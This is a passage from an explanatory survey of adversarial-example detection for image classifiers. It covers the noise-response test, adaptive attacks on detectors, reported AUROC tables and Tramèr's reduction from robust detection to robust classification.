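The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each of six closely related attacks, but only 21% from a simple one-step gradient attack and 55% from a repeated version of it. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can remove. They chose the combination of squeezers based on how well it did on the same attacks.

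### The noise-response test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image and measure how the logits move. They assume that a typical attack depends on a precise change to the image, so noise partly undoes it and moves the logits back towards the original class. Noise should not move the logits of an unaltered image in any preferred direction.

Let $y$ be the predicted class, $z$ another class and $\eta$ the noise. The test measures how far the noise moves the balance between the two logits towards $z$:

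$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big(f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big)-\big(f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big)$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The test therefore takes $g_{y,z}$, subtracts its average over ordinary training images of class $y$, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the result over many noisy copies of the image. It flags the image if, for any class $z$, this average exceeds the threshold for that pair.

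For example, suppose an image has a logit of 9 for cat and 5 for dog, and noise narrows the gap from 4 to 2.5 on average, a shift of 1.5 towards dog. If ordinary cat images shift by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised value is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 3. This is suspicious even though the network still predicts "cat" on the noisy copies. Roth and colleagues found that noise alone didn't generally restore the original label, so a test that relied on the label changing would miss many attacks.

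When Roth and colleagues moved from adversarial examples in random directions, the original class tended to become more probable. Adversarial examples were unstable only in this sense, as they were on average slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than unaltered images (0.37 compared with 0.27). Roth and colleagues describe an adversarial example as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class. It was also much closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, at about 8% of the distance for one standard attack, which may be why noise favours the original class over the others.

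The test detected 99.1% of altered images for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 0.2% of unaltered ones, against an attack that was not designed to evade it. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with at most 1.9% false alarms. A second classifier, trained on the same statistics, could often recover the original label. It raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy on attacked images to 92.7%, from 2.6% without any defence.

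### Results against adaptive attacks

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that took the noise into account. The detection rate for the Wide ResNet fell to 71.4% and false alarms rose to 4.5%. They considered this detection rate remarkably high, but the test missed more than a quarter of the attacked images. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study showed that the test was flawed when the attacker had full access to the network.

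Xu and colleagues report that an adaptive attack on feature squeezing succeeded on 68% of MNIST images when it could change pixels freely, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

Other defences have failed too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. A detector that passes its designers' own adaptive test may therefore only have faced a weak attack. Such tests are still necessary, and *GraphRectify*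 (2026) includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

### Kalita and Singh's adversarial tests

Kalita and Singh, whose consistency score added almost nothing to confidence on clean images, predicted that it would do better than confidence under attack. In October 2026 they reported tests on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, using a standard attack that ignored the detector. The AUROCs for separating clean from attacked images, in percent, were:

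| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Consistency score, all six changes | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 58.3 | 22.4 | 6.1 |
| Change in last-layer features | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

MSP falls below 50% because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class, so attacked images get higher MSP scores than clean ones. The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs at every budget.

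Kalita and Singh's noise-only score failed, although Roth and colleagues had also used noise. Softmax saturation is a likely reason, because Kalita and Singh's score uses labels and top probabilities, while Roth and colleagues' test uses logits, which are computed before the softmax. The best score in the table was the change in last-layer features, which are also computed before the softmax. The two studies may also have used different amounts of noise.

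Kalita and Singh then ran an adaptive attack on four of the networks. It tried to make the wrong prediction stable under the six mild changes, and they varied how much weight it gave to this goal:

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label (%) | AUROC of consistency score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98 | 81 |
| 4/255 | Moderate | 70 | 67 |
| 4/255 | Heavy | 6 | 9 |
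| 8/255 | None | 100 | 76 |
| 8/255 | Moderate | 86 | 67 |
| 8/255 | Heavy | 9 | 5 |

The trade-off arises because the attacker must both change the label and pass the consistency check within one small perturbation budget. A single nearby image that the network misclassifies is enough to change the label. To pass the check as well, the attacker needs an image whose rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies get the same wrong label, and there may be no such image within the budget. When the attack put a heavy weight on stability, it mostly produced images that were unusually stable but still correctly classified.

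The AUROC of 9% is less serious than it seems, because 94% of the images that the detector failed to separate had not fooled the classifier. The result at the moderate budget of 8/255 is more worrying, since 86% of attacks changed the label and the detector's AUROC was only 67%.

Even that figure combines successful and failed attacks. At 4/255, 30% of attacks failed and the reported average AUROC was 67%. If the failed attacks had an AUROC of 30%, the successful ones would need 83% to produce that average. Kalita and Singh don't report the two groups separately, but among attacked images the consistency score distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 87%, so successful attacks were probably easier to detect than the average suggests. They tried only one adaptive objective, with 20 steps, and don't claim that the detector is robust.

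### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the correct label.

In this argument, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or gives the correct label. The theorem states that any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of images. The new classifier works as follows:

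1. Run the detector on the image $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

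$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$, so if it accepts $x'$, it labels it correctly.

To see why the distance halves, imagine images along a line, with a cat at position 0 and a detector that is robust up to distance 8. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, a search within distance 4 covers positions 0 to 8, where every image the detector accepts is labeled "cat". If the attacker could move it to 6, the same search would cover 2 to 10, and an accepted image at 9 might be labeled "dog". Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

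The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. However, it then also rejects clean images too close to a boundary. The proof requires a point halfway between two images, which exists for the usual pixel distances.

Both constructions require a search that is generally intractable for a deep network, so they aren't practical defences. But they need no new training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the networks do much worse on new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has established that extra computing time doesn't help. If it doesn't, a robust detector would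 be as surprising as the slow but robust classifier it implies.

### Checking published claims

The reduction makes it possible to compare a detector's claim with the best known robust classifier at half the distance. Tramèr estimates the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%. This may count some images twice, so the real claim can be even stronger. The classifier results date from 2021 or earlier:

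| Detector | Data | Claimed distance $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ (%) | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | at least 67 | 54 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Noise response | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Tramèr examined 14 detectors. The detection claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best known. None of the designers had claimed such a breakthrough, so either they had made one by accident or their detection claims were wrong. Tramèr thinks the claims were wrong mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

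The noise-response test is one of the two exceptions, but only because of which results were used to calculate its 66%. That figure matches the adaptive test on one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks (100 − 2.8 − 24.5 − 6.2 = 66.5). The Wide ResNet's results against the ordinary attack would give 95.1% (100 − 0.2 − 0.9 − 3.8), far above the best classifier's 79%. The later study found flaws in the noise-response test, so a claim that is plausible by this standard can still be wrong.

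A more recent detector, in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 55.9% to 83.1% under the paper's own adaptive attack. With a much weaker classifier, it raised robust accuracy from 6.8% to 77.4%, so nearly all the protection came from the detector. By Tramèr's argument, this result implies that there is a slow classifier with about 77% robust accuracy against perturbations half as large, if the figure counts false alarms as errors.

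### What the reduction leaves open

Detectors with a mathematical guarantee are easier to assess because their robustness doesn't depend on which attacks someone tried. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector with the best certified classifier at half the distance. For a detection distance of 8/255, the detector's robust accuracy was 37% and the classifier's was 39%. For 16/255, they were 32% and 33%. The detector was practical to run, so the reduction doesn't rule out detectors that achieve the same robustness with less computation.

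Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, pursue this by limiting how fast a network's outputs can change. Let $L$ be the largest change in the outputs per unit of Euclidean change in the image. Moving from a successfully attacked image back to the original flips the prediction, so the inequality Kalita and Singh use for label flips limits the attacked image's margin to at most $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, this limit is about 0.71, so a detector that rejects every image with a margin of 0.71 or less catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever the method.

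It also rejects ordinary images with small margins. For most standard networks, nobody knows a useful value of $L$, so the detectors estimate it for each image and can certify only some of their rejections. In tests on a CIFAR-10 VGG16, they rejected every successful attack, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them. But at a budget of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training lowered this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Tramèr counts false alarms as errors, so by that measure robust accuracy could be at most about 6% before adversarial training and 68% after.

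The theorem also requires attacks to be measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a system that adapts to a batch of unlabelled test images before classifying them. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) reports that combining this adaptation with the option to reject inputs improved robustness.

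The theorem also does not apply to unfamiliar natural images. A photograph of an elephant seal is not a slightly altered photograph of a sea lion, so the difficulty of robust classification does not limit how well a detector could recognise the elephant seal photograph as new.
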